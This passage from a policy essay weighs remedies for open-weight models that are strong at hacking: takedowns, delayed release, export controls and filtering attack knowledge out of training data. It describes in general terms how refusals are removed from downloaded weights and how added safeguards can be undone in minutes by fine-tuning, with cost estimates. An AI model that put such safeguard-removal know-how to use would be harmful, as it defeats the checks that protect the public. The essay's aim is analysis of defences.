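Takedowns of models without refusals would have little effect on most security teams. A team with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can usually afford the $1,200 to $4,400 that Anthropic's researchers estimated for removing its refusals, and doing so itself would avoid the risks of using a stranger's file. Students, small firms and independent researchers would lose more, because they depend on free copies of smaller models. A platform could avoid this by removing only the models that tests show are strong at hacking.

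#### A head start before release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Axios reports that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments first. This has no downside for defenders and gives some of them time to find and fix flaws before everybody has the model. But two weeks is very short. Many organisations still hadn't installed the fix for EternalBlue two months after its release. A longer delay would help more, but it would also give competitors time to overtake the model, so a developer is unlikely to wait longer unless its competitors do too.

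#### Export controls

The United States has tried once to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone had published. In May, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

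A government could write a narrower rule for altered weights, but it would be useless against an abliterated GLM-5.3, because the original comes from China and a foreign buyer can download and alter it without an American firm's help. Such a rule makes sense only for weights with valuable private training, which resemble the exploits and expertise that governments already control in some cases. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked because the company ran the models on its own servers and could switch off access, which nobody can do with a file that thousands of people hold.

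Even a narrow rule could burden defenders. A testing company with offices in London and Washington might need a licence to send its own model between them. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even if both people are in the same room.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among mainly Western countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control list. According to Happe and colleagues, the wording hindered ordinary security work, such as telling a researcher abroad about a flaw or paying a foreigner for finding one. After protests from researchers and companies, the United States declined to apply the original version, and the members later narrowed it. To avoid similar problems, a rule on altered weights would need exceptions from the start for testing, incident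 response and work within one company.

#### Leaving attack knowledge out of training

The other remedies try to control copies of a dangerous model. A developer can instead train a model that has less knowledge of attacks, so that removing its refusals exposes less. AISI describes joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering dangerous material out of the training data was over ten times as effective against later fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. Attackers could undo those added safeguards in minutes with a few dozen examples. The filtering had no significant effect on the model's general performance.

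That experiment concerned biological threats and used fairly small models. The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. This weakness matters more for hacking, because an agent with internet access can read published exploits and manuals as it works, and much of the skill of attacking software lies in understanding how it works.

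Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. The Next Web reports that the previous model scored 33%, so filtering reduced the new model's gain by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. The model probably learned most of its hacking ability from ordinary programming data, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the product much worse.

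Filtering reduces the model's performance by the same 9.5 points for an honest penetration tester as for a criminal. Refusals can depend on who is asking, but this loss can't, so no vetting scheme can restore the knowledge. The tester could restore some of it by fine-tuning the model on the firm's own exploits. The firm would then have a private model that is better at attacks than anything its rivals or criminals can download, and therefore much more worth stealing than the stripped model it would otherwise have used. A developer that filters its training data could reduce this risk by also offering vetted customers an unfiltered version on its own servers, where it keeps control of the weights.
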